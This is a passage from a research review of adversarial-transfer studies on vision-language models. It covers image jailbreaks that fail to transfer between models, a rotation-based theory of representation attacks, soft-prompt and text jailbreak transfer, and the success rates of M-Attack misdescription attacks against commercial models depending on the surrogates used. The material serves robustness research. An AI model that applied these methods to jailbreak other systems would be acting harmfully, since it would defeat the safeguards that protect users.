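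Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. In each model, a vision encoder turns the picture into features, a small connector network converts the features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The team optimised images against 30 of these models, one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for but on no other, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

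Attacking an ensemble of models did not improve transfer either. One image could jailbreak eight models at once, and finding it took about as many steps as finding an image for one model, but it failed on every model outside the ensemble. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that Rando and colleagues also found almost no transfer in 2024, using models without a separate connector.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the point at which transfer begins. They took models with identical starting parameters and trained some on extra data. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the answers were. An image made on one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training on the same data weakened the effect. After three passes instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.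 The attack did not transfer at all to a model whose connector had first been trained in a separate stage. For the other targets, attacking eight near-copies together raised transfer almost to the maximum.

They suggested that an image may give an attack too much freedom. Their images had 512 × 512 × 3 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits, compared with about 100 digits for the number of possible short adversarial texts. With so many options, an attack can easily find an image that works on eight particular models and no others.

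This cannot be the whole explanation, because M-Attack's images transfer even though it has a huge number of options. It works on pictures with 224 × 224 × 3 values and can shift each value by up to 16 steps either way, so the number of possible changes has about 229,000 digits. Constraints on the search may matter more than the number of options. M-Attack's images have to work for hundreds of different crops, and Schaeffer and colleagues thought that better constraints might produce transferable jailbreaks.

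### Two networks that give the same answers

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues published in October 2025, offers a different explanation. It distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the numbers that pass between its layers. All models receive the same kind of input, but each may arrange its internal numbers differently.

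The argument starts with two networks that always give the same answers. The first computes φ(x), a list of H internal numbers, and combines them using weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second uses the same numbers transformed by an invertible matrix Q, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, so f̃(x) = w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x)

If the attacker changes the input to x + δ, both networks compute the same function of the new input, so the attack transfers perfectly. Suppose instead that the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second network's changes by

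w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which requires the two representations to line up along the direction that affects the output.

When w = (3, 4), a perturbation of length 0.1 in the same direction is δ = (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the first network's output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. If Q rotates every vector by 90 degrees, Qδ = (−0.08, 0.06), and the second network's output changes by −0.24 + 0.24 = 0. The attack has no effect on the second network, although the two networks agree on every possible input.

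To find out how much transfer to expect in general, the paper lets Q be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest perturbation of a given length points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = w · (Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H. R is positive or negative with equal probability, which gives it a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H. In half of all cases, the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

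For large H, R is close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√H. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, a typical size for a language model's internal representation, this is √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. The effect on the second network is on average 1.2% as large as the effect on the first, and it may be in either direction.

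The paper's heading for this result describes the fall as exponential, but the average shrinks only with the square root of H, so four times as many dimensions halve it. The probability of strong transfer does fall exponentially. It obeys

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the limit is about 3 in a billion.

The proof shows that agreement on all inputs isn't enough to make an internal attack transfer. It is less informative about attacks on the input, because it assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, whereas real networks often disagree on adversarial examples. Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges.

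### Tests on classifiers and language models

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The team looked for a single perturbation that would move 20 images from one CIFAR-10 class to another. Perturbations added to the images fooled the other networks about as often as the attacked one, or slightly less often. Perturbations added at an internal layer worked on the attacked network but much less often on the others, and using more surrogates didn't help. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there.

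For language models, the team compared text with "soft prompts", which are learned numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts made for one of eight independently developed models almost never affected the others. But they transferred consistently between 13 variants that the team made by fine-tuning one Llama model on different data.

The two groups differed in geometry as the theory predicts. The average cosine between the internal representations of any two fine-tuned variants was above 0.9, while for independent models it was below 0.05. Another common similarity measure, CKA, was less informative, with scores from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. CKA ignores rotations, so two models can score highly even if they arrange the same information along different directions, as the two networks in the proof do.

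The team then returned to the kind of model on which image jailbreaks had failed. They optimised adversarial text on two of 16 models at a time and tested it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the target, and was generally higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

They argue that text is the real input of such a model, while an image acts more like an internal change because the encoder and connector convert it before it reaches the language model. In their measurements, no two models had similar image representations just after the connector. When they directly optimised the numbers that the connector normally passes to the language model, the attack did transfer. Someone who can only upload a picture cannot set those numbers directly, but the experiment suggests that the connector stops image jailbreaks from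 transferring.

### Why wrong descriptions transfer

The claim that image attacks behave like internal attacks is too broad, because it doesn't fit the misdescription attacks. Their images also pass through an encoder and usually a connector, yet M-Attack had reached a 95% success rate against GPT-4o seven months before the paper appeared.

A narrower version can accommodate both results. It holds that transfer depends on whether an attack relies on something all the models had to learn. Any useful model has to recognise a dog in a picture of a dog, so training pushes different models towards roughly the same function from pictures to descriptions. An attack that makes a photograph look like a dog to several encoders exploits that shared function. A jailbreak image, however, has to produce a signal that makes the language model comply, and nothing in ordinary training makes two connectors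 pass on the same strange pattern in the same way.

The history of the misdescription attacks supports this. AttackVLM, which matches whole pictures on one encoder, succeeded at most 2% of the time against the three main models of March 2025. Success rates rose as researchers added more surrogates and more varied crops, which favour changes that work for many encoders. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) makes the related argument that earlier attacks overfit the surrogate because they rely only on its final layer.

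Commercial models may also contain encoders much like the surrogates. Jia and colleagues note that many multimodal models use CLIP or a similar public encoder, but companies don't disclose which encoders their commercial models use. If those models use similar encoders, shared pretraining would help the attacker, as it did among deepfake detectors.

Zhao and colleagues found signs that the match matters. They ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of surrogates that divided images into patches of the same size:

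| Target | Two encoders with 14-pixel patches | Two encoders with 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 (extended thinking) | 6% | 70% |

The original M-Attack's 37% success rate against Claude 3.7 could therefore reflect a poor choice of surrogates as much as any robustness in the model. The results do not show which encoder each company used, because the surrogates also differed in size and training data.

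A similar encoder cannot be enough for every attack to transfer, since image jailbreaks failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. But the two lines of research differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked whole models, did not restrict themselves to small changes to the image, and needed one image that worked for many different requests. Li and colleagues attacked encoders alone, kept each photograph recognisable, and needed the target only to describe it wrongly. Running both attacks on the same surrogates and targets would be a much better test.

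### Surrogates trained on another model's answers

Fine-tuned variants of one model start from the same parameters, so their shared weaknesses are unsurprising. A distilled model has a weaker link to its teacher, because it learns from the teacher's outputs and may start from different parameters. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that jailbreaks built on a student model transferred better to its teacher after distillation, even when the training data left out the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

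The two-network argument is one possible explanation. Training on the teacher's answers brings the student's function closer to the teacher's, so an attack on their shared input should affect both more similarly, even if their internal representations differ. Papernot and colleagues relied on the same effect when they copied hosted classifiers in 2016. But a student that matches its teacher on ordinary inputs may not share all of its weaknesses, as Yang and colleagues found with their surrogates for antivirus products.
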